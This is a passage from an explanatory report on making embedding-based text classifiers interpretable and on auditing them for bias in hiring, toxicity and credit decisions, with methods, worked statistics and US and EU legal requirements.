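*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses a few hundred anchor texts instead of questions. They are chosen from the same 6.8 million texts, each as far as possible from those already chosen. Each column holds the cosine between the text's embedding and one anchor's. With 500 anchors and AnglE embeddings, this method scores 82.8 on similarity, 38.7 on clustering and 46.7 on search. It outperforms all the question-based methods in the table and uses far fewer columns than the best of them.

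A person can read the anchor text, but its cosine similarity with a note is harder to interpret. Suppose chest pain and follow-up appointments are represented by perpendicular vectors of equal length. An anchor that mentions both has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a note that mentions only chest pain, and the same similarity with a note that mentions only an appointment. The column doesn't show which part of the anchor the note shares.

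In a real example from Tang and colleagues, one of the three anchors with the highest values for the same lung cancer note describes people born under the zodiac sign Cancer, with a similarity of 0.497. An expert would probably delete that column as irrelevant, although its values may well reflect the disease. Unrelated anchors also have values far from zero. In Wang and colleagues' example, a paper title about recognising names in text has a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor on the same subject and 0.38 to one about an antenna.

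The algebra explains why the scores stay so high. If all embeddings have length 1, column j is aⱼ·x, where aⱼ is the anchor's embedding and x the text's. A linear classifier with weights w₁, w₂, … then computes

w₁(a₁·x) + w₂(a₂·x) + … = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)·x

This is a linear classifier on the original embedding whose weights must be a combination of the anchors. With 500 anchors and 1,024 coordinates, it can still use about half of the dimensions, and Takeshita and colleagues found that embeddings lose little performance when a random half of their coordinates is missing. Deleting one anchor therefore probably removes about as little information as deleting one coordinate. Wang and colleagues rate their method's interpretability as medium, below that of questions and word counts. The anchors are useful examples of what a direction responds to, but they don't give the expert columns to edit.

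They also tried dividing the embedding by aspect. They took four encoders, trained separately for grammar, similarity of meaning, sentiment and logical inference, used each to compute a text's similarities to 200 anchors, and joined the results. An expert could then delete the sentiment block. This version averaged 61.4 on three similarity datasets, compared with 81.4 for the undivided one, though some of the loss may come from the encoders rather than the division. Deleting the sentiment block also doesn't guarantee that sentiment is gone, because training one encoder for sentiment doesn't keep it out of the other three blocks.

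### Answers that carry more than the question

A column of answers with a clear heading can still measure something else. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of texts, each with a yes/no question and known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average, but close to chance for a question about whether the text concerned mathematics research. The texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models labeled most of them "yes". That column would mean something like "contains numbers and formulas". The remedy, as with the labels of sparse features, is to test the question on texts that lack the property but resemble those that have it.

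A second fault can occur even when the answers are accurate. Research on it comes mostly from image recognition, where a concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties of a picture and then predicts the category from those. Leakage means that a predicted property carries information that the true property doesn't. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes one form of it as

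I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true property, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the category, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. In the other form, the model's version of one property contains too much information about a second property.

Suppose the hospital stores the probability of "yes" instead of a 0 or 1. Two notes from different clinics both mention chest pain, but the model gives the first 0.98 and the second 0.90 because the clinics write differently. A weight of +10 turns this difference into 0.8 points of score. If the first clinic sees more pneumonia, training may favor such a weight, and the classifier then also uses the "chest pain" column as a sign of which clinic wrote the note. Rounding both values to 1 removes the difference.

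*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicted "male" partly from a property called "young", where it had stored the name of a basketball team. The example shows why high accuracy on the properties isn't enough to ensure that they hold only what their names state. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) traces strong leakage in one widely used design to its continuous scores, from which the final classifier can infer the category.

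Continuous answers sometimes predict better than binary ones. When Benara and colleagues replaced their language models with one small network that answered all 674 questions, storing probabilities instead of 0 and 1 raised the average correlation from 0.111 to 0.113. The gain could come from leakage, or from probabilities capturing cases where a question half fits. It is small enough that a hospital that wants control should round the probabilities to 0 or 1.

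Rounding doesn't stop all leakage, since wrong answers can follow a pattern. If the model wrongly finds chest pain in a tenth of one clinic's notes and never in another's, the column still contains information about the clinic. To test for this, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks the properties by how strongly their true values correlate with the category, then adds them one at a time, starting with the weakest, which should be irrelevant. At each step, it compares how well the model's answers and the true values predict the category. If the model's answers do better, the excess is leakage. The hospital could run this test on a few hundred notes for which doctors have answered the questions.

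A low leakage score is reassuring only if the classifier uses the columns. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the standard design scored 0.052 for leakage about the category, and another design scored only 0.002. But the second design predicts the category directly from the image, so nothing pushed its named properties to carry extra information about the category.

### Questions that nobody wrote

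Accuracy falls when the list of questions is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to recognise birds from photographs. A model that could use only 22 named properties was right 47.6% of the time, while one that could also use 500 unnamed columns was right 73.3% of the time.

He argues from such results that some leakage is useful, provided that the named columns keep their meaning. Training therefore adds a penalty for mistakes the model makes when its predicted properties are replaced with the true ones. The model then has to use the true values, and can use the unnamed columns only for what the named columns don't cover. For each bird, he compared the five columns with the largest weights in this model and in the restricted one. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the restricted model. Without the penalty, they shared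 only 2.0.

This is a good argument for someone who wants accuracy and partial explanations. It doesn't help the hospital much, because gender or the appointment date could be encoded in the 500 unnamed columns, which the expert still couldn't read. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn unwanted shortcuts that can harm fairness and privacy, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address it.

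The hospital can instead add more questions. Benara and colleagues suggest showing a language model the texts on which the classifier makes its largest errors and having it write new questions about them. The doctor can read the heading of each new column and reject the column before training. The list of sparse features could supply more candidates. This takes longer than adding 500 unnamed columns and may not recover all the lost accuracy, since some of what helps a prediction is hard to put into words.

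### Editing the text before embedding it

If the hospital wants to keep its embeddings, it can remove the unintended feature from the notes before embedding them. Anyone can read the edited note and see what has changed, and the method works with embeddings from any provider.

*Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 2,000 Amazon reviews. The aim was to hide whether a review was positive or negative while keeping everything else, including the type of product. In the most successful procedure, GPT-4 first listed the parts of a review that revealed its sentiment, then rewrote the review without them. Three people followed the same two steps for 152 reviews. A logistic regression on mean-pooled embeddings, trained on reviews edited in the same way, was then used to predict the original sentiment.

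| Treatment | Sentiment recovered | Product type recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4 | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Removal by GPT-4 | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Removal by people | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Projection of the embedding | 52.4% | 94.6% |

Guessing would be right about half of the time, so most of the signal survived the editing. The sample for people was small, so their figures have margins of error of about 15 percentage points, too wide to rank them against GPT-4. The method in the last row leaves the text unchanged and projects the difference between the average embeddings of positive and negative reviews out of the embeddings. Its much better result overstates how well it works, because the test used a linear classifier, the kind of probe that such a projection defeats. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues didn't try a non-linear one.

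Current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of early 2024 and would probably edit better. But people also struggled with the task, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the reviews themselves. "The battery died after two days" states no opinion, but readers can still tell that the customer was unhappy. An editor can hide the customer's opinion only by deleting the fact about the battery. The hospital summaries in Liu and colleagues' study suggest a similar difficulty, since they still revealed something about patients' race.

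Sentiment is a deliberately hard case because it runs through a whole review. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues expect names and addresses to be easier to remove, and the same should hold for a line such as "Follow-up booked for Friday". The hospital could delete such lines from every note, recompute the embeddings and train a probe to predict which notes had one. If the probe still succeeds, the rest of the note also indicates the appointment, and further editing will start to remove medical facts.

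### Classifying under a written rule

The hospital could also drop the trained classifier and give a strong language model an instruction, such as "Decide from the symptoms alone whether this is pneumonia, and ignore the patient's gender and appointments." This requires no training examples, and doctors can read the instruction, argue about it and change it in a minute.

Prompting is not always as accurate as a trained classifier, as Zschache and Hartwig's test on the nuclear waste submissions showed. The categories were specific to the project, and about 190 labelled examples may have conveyed them better than a description could. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a hospital with labelled notes can measure it by running both methods on the same held-out notes.

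It is harder to establish whether the model follows the rule. When the model answers straight away, it computes a list of numbers h for the last token and compares the scores of the possible answers. For a yes/no answer, the difference between the scores is

s = (u_yes − u_no)·h

where u_yes and u_no are the rows for the two words in the model's output matrix. So a prompted model is also a linear classifier on an embedding. The instruction changes h, but nobody can read from h whether gender has stopped mattering. If the model writes out its reasons first, those reasons become part of the text behind h, without showing that they are the only influence on it.

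Some evidence suggests that instructions of this kind can fail. Liu and colleagues found that telling a Llama model to stay neutral about demographics barely affected how well a probe could predict race. The model had eight billion parameters and was writing summaries, so a stronger model making diagnoses may behave differently. Rules that call for judgment are also hard to apply consistently. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the instructions for their automatic judge, but its ratings still agreed only moderately with the researchers' own.

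The hospital can combine the rule with the table of questions. It asks the strong model separate questions about fever, chest pain and a runny nose instead of asking for a diagnosis, rounds the answers to 0 or 1, and uses them as inputs to a linear classifier. A patient's gender may still affect the model's answer about chest pain, but a doctor can check that answer against the note, which is much easier than checking why a model chose a diagnosis.

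## Auditing a classifier whose inputs cannot be read

Many people who are responsible for a classifier can't rebuild it with readable inputs. For example, an employer may buy a tool that screens job applications, or a forum may use another company's toxicity classifier. If such a system runs on embeddings, an auditor can't read through its input columns and remove the ones it shouldn't use. The auditor can still edit the texts and see whether the decisions change, which doesn't require understanding the embedding.

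### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare error rates between groups; edit texts and compare the results | Whether the embedding encodes an attribute that the classifier currently ignores |
| Embeddings and classifier weights | Train probes; calculate how far an attribute moves the score; erase it and rerun the classifier | Which words the information came from, except by editing the text |
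| The language model's internals | Trace a score back to words; switch off sparse features while the model runs | What features without an entry or a clear label contribute |

Even at the lowest level, an auditor should ask for scores as well as decisions. Suppose an employer shortlists applicants who score above 0.5, and a different first name lowers one applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The decision stays the same, so an auditor who sees only decisions would miss the effect. If the employer later raises the threshold to 0.7, the name determines whether this applicant is shortlisted.

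An auditor who has the embeddings and the weights w can calculate how much an edit changes a linear classifier's score by taking the dot product of w and the difference between the two versions' embeddings. The same method gives the difference between two groups' average scores from their average embeddings. A large difference between embeddings may leave the score unchanged, so the distance between them is a poor guide to the classifier's decisions.

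Audits that measure only the distance between groups' embeddings can go badly wrong. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compares six embedding models of the kind used in job matching by the average cosine between men's and women's biographies in the same profession. An initial test treated every pairing of a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation, up to 290 million in one profession. By that test, the evidence for a difference of 0.0046 between two models was overwhelming, although the pairs reused a few thousand biographies. Yadav then compared the models using one figure per profession across the 28 professions. One kind of fine-tuning lowered the average cosine from 0.776 to 0.599, which looked like a clear increase in bias. But the difference was unstable, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav subtracted the average embedding or removed the directions with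 the most variance. Subtracting the same average from every embedding does not change what a linear classifier can do, because its constant term can absorb the shift.

### Why a coordinate is not a reason

In a logistic regression on embeddings, each coordinate's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly. If coordinate 417 has the value 0.05 and the weight 3, it adds 0.15 to the score. It is then true that "coordinate 417 raised the score", but an applicant can't respond to that statement and a manager can't judge whether it has anything to do with the job. Rotating the embeddings and weights together would also divide the same score differently among the coordinates.

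Even the largest contribution explains little of the score. Suppose each of 768 coordinates adds or subtracts 0.05, with random signs. The absolute values of the contributions add up to 38.4, but the contributions mostly cancel, so the score is typically about 0.05·√768 ≈ 1.4 away from zero. A list of the ten most influential coordinates would leave out the other 758, which together largely determine the score.

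More elaborate methods don't help if they explain the prediction using the same numbers. Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among its inputs, give coordinate i of a linear classifier the contribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) when the coordinates are independent, where x̄ᵢ is the coordinate's average. This defines the contribution better, but an auditor still can't tell what the coordinate represents.

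### Attributing a score to words

Words are easier to discuss. The simplest method deletes one word, runs the text again and records how much the score changes, which needs only the scores. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Opitz and colleagues survey, needs the model's internals. It starts from an uninformative reference input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and averages the slope of the score along the way. If e is a word's starting list of numbers and e′ is the reference, the word's contribution is

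(e − e′) · (average slope of the score with respect to e)

This multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so each word's total stays the same if the starting lists are rotated and the model is adjusted to match. The totals for all the words add up to the difference between the text's score and the reference's score. For "gay couple, please advise", an auditor could see a figure next to "gay", as in the word-count table.

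Systems that rank CVs often compare each CV's embedding with that of the job description. The similarity depends on both texts, so the methods that Opitz and colleagues describe attribute it to pairs of words, one from each text. In one example, the contributions of all pairs added up to within 0.001 of the similarity, which was 0.618. This exact version requires some fine-tuning of the embedding model, so an auditor who uses it gets an explanation of a slightly different model from the one in use. The version for unmodified models is only approximate.

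With mean pooling, a text's score is the average of w·xᵢ over its tokens plus a constant, so each token has an exact share. That share can also reflect other words, because xᵢ comes from the last layer, after attention has mixed in the rest of the text. For example, the share for "couple" may be high only because the word before it is "gay".

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) shows that breaking a score down by word may not reveal what caused a difference in it. The study used ColBERTv2, a search model that keeps one list of numbers per token. For each word in the query, the model finds the best match in the document, and the document's score is the sum of these matches. Kong scored invented profiles that differed only in a first name. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", a profile scored 0.25 lower with the name Neha than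 with Jasmine. The term for "doctor" was 0.011 higher, and the term for "who" was 0.030 lower. Across 55,440 such swaps, the terms for words like "who" and "is" changed on average 1.44 times as much as those for "experienced" and the profession, and 1.14 times as much as those for the profession alone. Kong could attribute the difference to the name, rather than to words like "who", because nothing else in the profile had changed.

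Deleting words one at a time can also hide an influence. Suppose a CV contains "she", "her" and "women's chess club". If the model can infer the applicant's gender from any one of these alone, deleting just one changes nothing, so all three receive a contribution of zero. Deleting them all together could still change the score. Even if "chess" received a large contribution, the auditor couldn't tell whether the classifier rewards an interest in chess or a hobby that is more common among men.

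Attribution therefore helps an auditor decide what to test. If "chess" has a high attribution score, the auditor can write CVs with and without the word, for men and for women, and compare the classifier's outputs.

### Comparing error rates between groups

For a toxicity classifier, the auditor collects comments, has people label them as abusive or harmless, and sorts them by the group they mention. For each group, the auditor then calculates how often the classifier flags harmless comments and how often it misses abusive ones. Suppose it flags 24 of 200 harmless comments that mention gay people (12%) and 8 of 200 other harmless comments (4%). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points, so a real gap is likely but its size is uncertain.

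Hiring classifiers are harder to audit because nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview. Past decisions are a poor standard if the people who made them were biased. Employers in the United States therefore often compare selection rates, using the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that selects 30% of one group and 20% of another. The ratio is 20/30 ≈ 0.67, below the rule's limit of 0.8, so the system is suspect.

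Comparing a system's results across groups can reveal a gap but not its cause. *ConFit v2* (2025) presents an embedding-based system for matching CVs to jobs, trained on recruitment data in which 72% of the CVs came from men. Adding information about gender to the CVs widened the gap between men and women in the rankings by about 10% with one training method and about 6% with another. The gap already existed without that information, and it might come from other words that indicate gender or from real differences in experience.

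### Changing one attribute at a time

Paired texts get closer to the cause because the two versions have everything else in common. The test has five steps.

1. Collect real texts of the kind that the classifier will receive.
2. Copy each text and change only the attribute, such as a first name and the pronouns that go with it.
3. Have someone check that the copy reads naturally and that the qualifications are the same.
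4. Run both versions and record the scores and decisions.
5. Repeat the test with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as another name from the same group.

Suppose the auditor tests 300 independent pairs and no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.0099, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no decision changes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. One changed decision among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

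A rate below 1% may still affect many people. If the employer receives 50,000 applications a year, up to 500 decisions could depend on the applicant's name. The result applies only to the attribute and the kind of text in the test. An auditor who changes the first names on 300 English CVs for accounting jobs learns nothing about the effect of age, or about CVs for nursing jobs.

The pairs must be independent, too. An auditor who tries ten pairs of names on each of 30 CVs also has 300 pairs. But if all ten pairs give the same result on each CV, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 10%. Kong's 55,440 swaps share 60 first names and 14 templates, and Kong warns against counting them as independent samples.

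The auditor should report how many decisions changed as well as the average difference, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran such pairs through thirteen language models. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The reported gap is 1.92 percentage points in favour of men, which implies about 48,000 pairs. The applicant's gender therefore changed about 5.4% of the decisions, nearly three times the gap. Claude 3 Haiku instead favoured women by 5.80 points, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gap.

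### Reversing a suspected shortcut

Some shortcuts depend on features that are hard to edit out of a text. If a toxicity classifier treats a casual style as a sign of abuse, changing the style means rewriting the whole comment. An auditor can instead collect texts that reverse this pattern, such as harmless casual comments and abusive formal ones. A classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut will get nearly all of these wrong, while one that ignores it should do about as well as on ordinary texts.

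Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. An ordinary test set would have followed the same pattern, so the classifier would have looked almost perfect. Only biographies of female professors and male nurses revealed its reliance on gender.

A lower score on the reversed texts doesn't by itself prove that the classifier relies on a shortcut, because abuse in formal language may be harder to recognise even for a classifier that doesn't use style. The auditor can check this by having people label the reversed texts without seeing the original labels. If they also make many mistakes, the texts are difficult, and the lower score is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

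### Job applications ranked by name

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the best-known audit of embedding-based hiring. Wilson and Caliskan used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and three embedding models built on Mistral-7B. They put a name at the top of each CV, ranked the CVs by cosine similarity to the job description, and selected the top 10%. For each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, they then ran a statistical test to check whether one group was overrepresented among the selected CVs.

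| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men's and Black men's names | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women's and Black women's names | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women's and Black men's names | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White and Black names that are equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

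The last row complicates the first, because it suggests that the models' choices may depend partly on how rare a name is. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose names that were equally common, the models favoured Black names more often than White ones. This makes little difference to applicants, since the names in a real pool do differ in frequency. But a developer who erases race from the embeddings may leave the effect of rare names in place.

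The percentages also show only how often the differences were significant, not how large they were. The 27 tests are far from independent, because they reuse the same names and one of the three models is a fine-tuned version of another. And 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, which isn't a whole number of tests. The result for White and Black men is much too consistent to dismiss on these grounds, although that comparison also used White names that were more common.

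In a follow-up, *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a CV ranked in the top five for a job would stay there under a different name. They used four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral, and based their design on interviews with companies that use language models for hiring. When they swapped names between races or genders, an average of 45.75% of the top-five CVs dropped out of the top five.

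They also ran the control from step 5. Replacing a name with another from the same race and gender group had a very similar effect, and so did some edits unrelated to names. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top-five CVs from the top five. Much of the 45.75% therefore comes from CVs ranked so closely that almost any edit reorders them. Without the control, all of it would have looked like an effect of race and gender.

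But instability alone should affect both directions about equally. With Mistral's model, 63% of the top-five CVs dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, and 28% when a woman's name became a man's. The other three models were more sensitive to the change from a woman's name to a man's. In a separate test of which names appeared most often in the top 10%, Mistral's model put White men first for 73% of the job advertisements, while Cohere's put White women first for 48%. An employer that replaces its embedding model therefore needs a new audit, even if nothing else in the system changes.

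Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose running such audits automatically. Language models write CVs without personal details for invented candidates, then produce variants with different identities. Some candidates are suitable for the job and others aren't, so the audit can also catch a system that favours a group's unqualified members. In a worked example with five jobs, 100 candidates and an embedding-based ranker, 86 of the 90 checks passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

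The results of such a report depend heavily on its definitions. One check passes if no more than 5% of candidates enter or leave the top ten. The highest figure was 3.2%, but most of the 100 candidates were never near the top ten, and a figure of 3.2% means that 16% of the shortlisted candidates lost their places. The variants also change several attributes at once. The one that changed the rankings most turned a young man without a disability into an older woman with one, so the audit can't show which of the three changes mattered.

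### Attributes that nobody tests

Each of these tests starts with an attribute that someone has chosen. An auditor who tests names may find nothing even if the classifier responds to something else in the CV that reveals the same information.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) show this with CVs that contain no names. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies, clubs and volunteer work typical of eight groups, defined by ethnicity and gender. They then tested 18 language models, which judged the CVs directly instead of comparing embeddings. The models could infer ethnicity with an F1 of at least 0.925 and gender with at least 0.911, and they tended to favour CVs with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. They could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and gender from hobbies and activities. Because the CVs had no names,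 a paired test that changed only names would have missed this.

Embedding models react to such details too. When Seshadri and colleagues changed awards, clubs and volunteer work along with the names, the share of CVs that dropped out of the top five, top ten and top 100 generally rose. The average rise was about 16 points for changes from White to Black identities and 3 for the reverse.

Tan and colleagues found their markers through local knowledge, which an auditor from another country might lack. An auditor can find more attributes to test by asking people who know the applicants, searching the training data with sparse features, or reading a random sample of the classifier's mistakes and noting what they have in common. None of these methods can establish that the list of attributes is complete.

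### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since long before text embeddings existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the written notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2022) adds that a lender may not leave out any principal reason, and that "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not specific enough.

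According to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022), the bureau stated in a 2022 circular that these duties also apply to lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with one about sample forms for refusals and another about algorithmic scores in hiring. The withdrawal did not repeal the rule, and the July 2026 manual still includes the duty to give specific reasons.

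In April 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, which is when a practice harms one group more without an intention to discriminate. A gap in approval rates is therefore no longer enough to show a violation of the regulation, though treating applicants differently because of their race or sex is still illegal. Lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, religion or sex, except for purposes such as monitoring home loans or testing their own compliance. Without those labels, a lender can't easily compare error rates between groups, but it can still test the classifier on paired texts.

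Embeddings make it harder to give reasons for a denial. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method of analysing credit, so a lender may use embeddings, but the lender needs a reason that the applicant can understand and evidence that this reason affected the score. With a word table or a table of answers, the lender can read both from the largest contributions. With an embedding, it has to propose a reason and test it. Suppose a loan application contains a written account of the applicant's income, and the classifier gives it 0.42 when approval requires 0.5. If replacing "irregular freelance work" with "a permanent job" raises the score to 0.61, the lender has some evidence for "irregular income" as a reason. This doesn't prove that it was the principal reason, because another edit might have raised the score further.

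Asking a language model to explain the score cannot replace this test, because the model may give a plausible explanation that had no influence on the score. In Tan and colleagues' study, asking for a written rationale didn't consistently make decisions fairer, and for some models it increased the differences between groups.

### Explanation and documentation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job applicants as high-risk, as Yashwant and colleagues note. Article 11 requires the provider of such a system to keep technical documentation of its design, data and test results, including possible discriminatory effects. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed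 in November 2025 to delay many of them, so an organisation has to check which ones already apply.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit score, that handing over a complex formula doesn't satisfy this right. A list of 768 weights would surely fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a paired test measures.

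Embeddings mainly change the evidence used in documentation. A provider can describe how it trained the embedding model and the classifier, and report its tests, without saying what any coordinate means. Explaining an individual decision is harder, as it is under American credit law, because someone has to find the explanation by experiment.

### Writing down the finding

A finding such as "we found no evidence of bias" leaves out which attributes the auditor tested and how large an effect the tests could have missed. Readers may also take it to mean that the auditor removed whatever the tests didn't detect. The form below reports these points separately, using invented results for a tool that screens job applications.

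| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| System and access | Logistic regression on 768-number embeddings, version of 2 November 2026. The auditor had the scores, the embeddings and the weights, but no access to the language model's internals. |
| Tested: first names | 300 English CVs for office jobs, each with a man's and a woman's name. No decision changed, so the rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence for such CVs. |
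| Tested: selection of qualified applicants | The tool selected 41% of 400 women and 44% of 400 men whom two recruiters had judged to be qualified. The gap is 3 points, with a margin of 7 either way. |
| Removed: career breaks | The developer applied LEACE and retrained the classifier. On 2,000 new CVs, half with a career break, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 78% to 51%, but a neural network still reached 63%. |
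| Unknown | Whether the classifier uses what the neural network found. Whether decisions depend on age, spoken languages, hobbies or attributes that nobody has listed. How the tool treats CVs in other languages or for other jobs. |
| Valid until | The developer changes the embedding model, the classifier, the threshold or the format of the CVs. |
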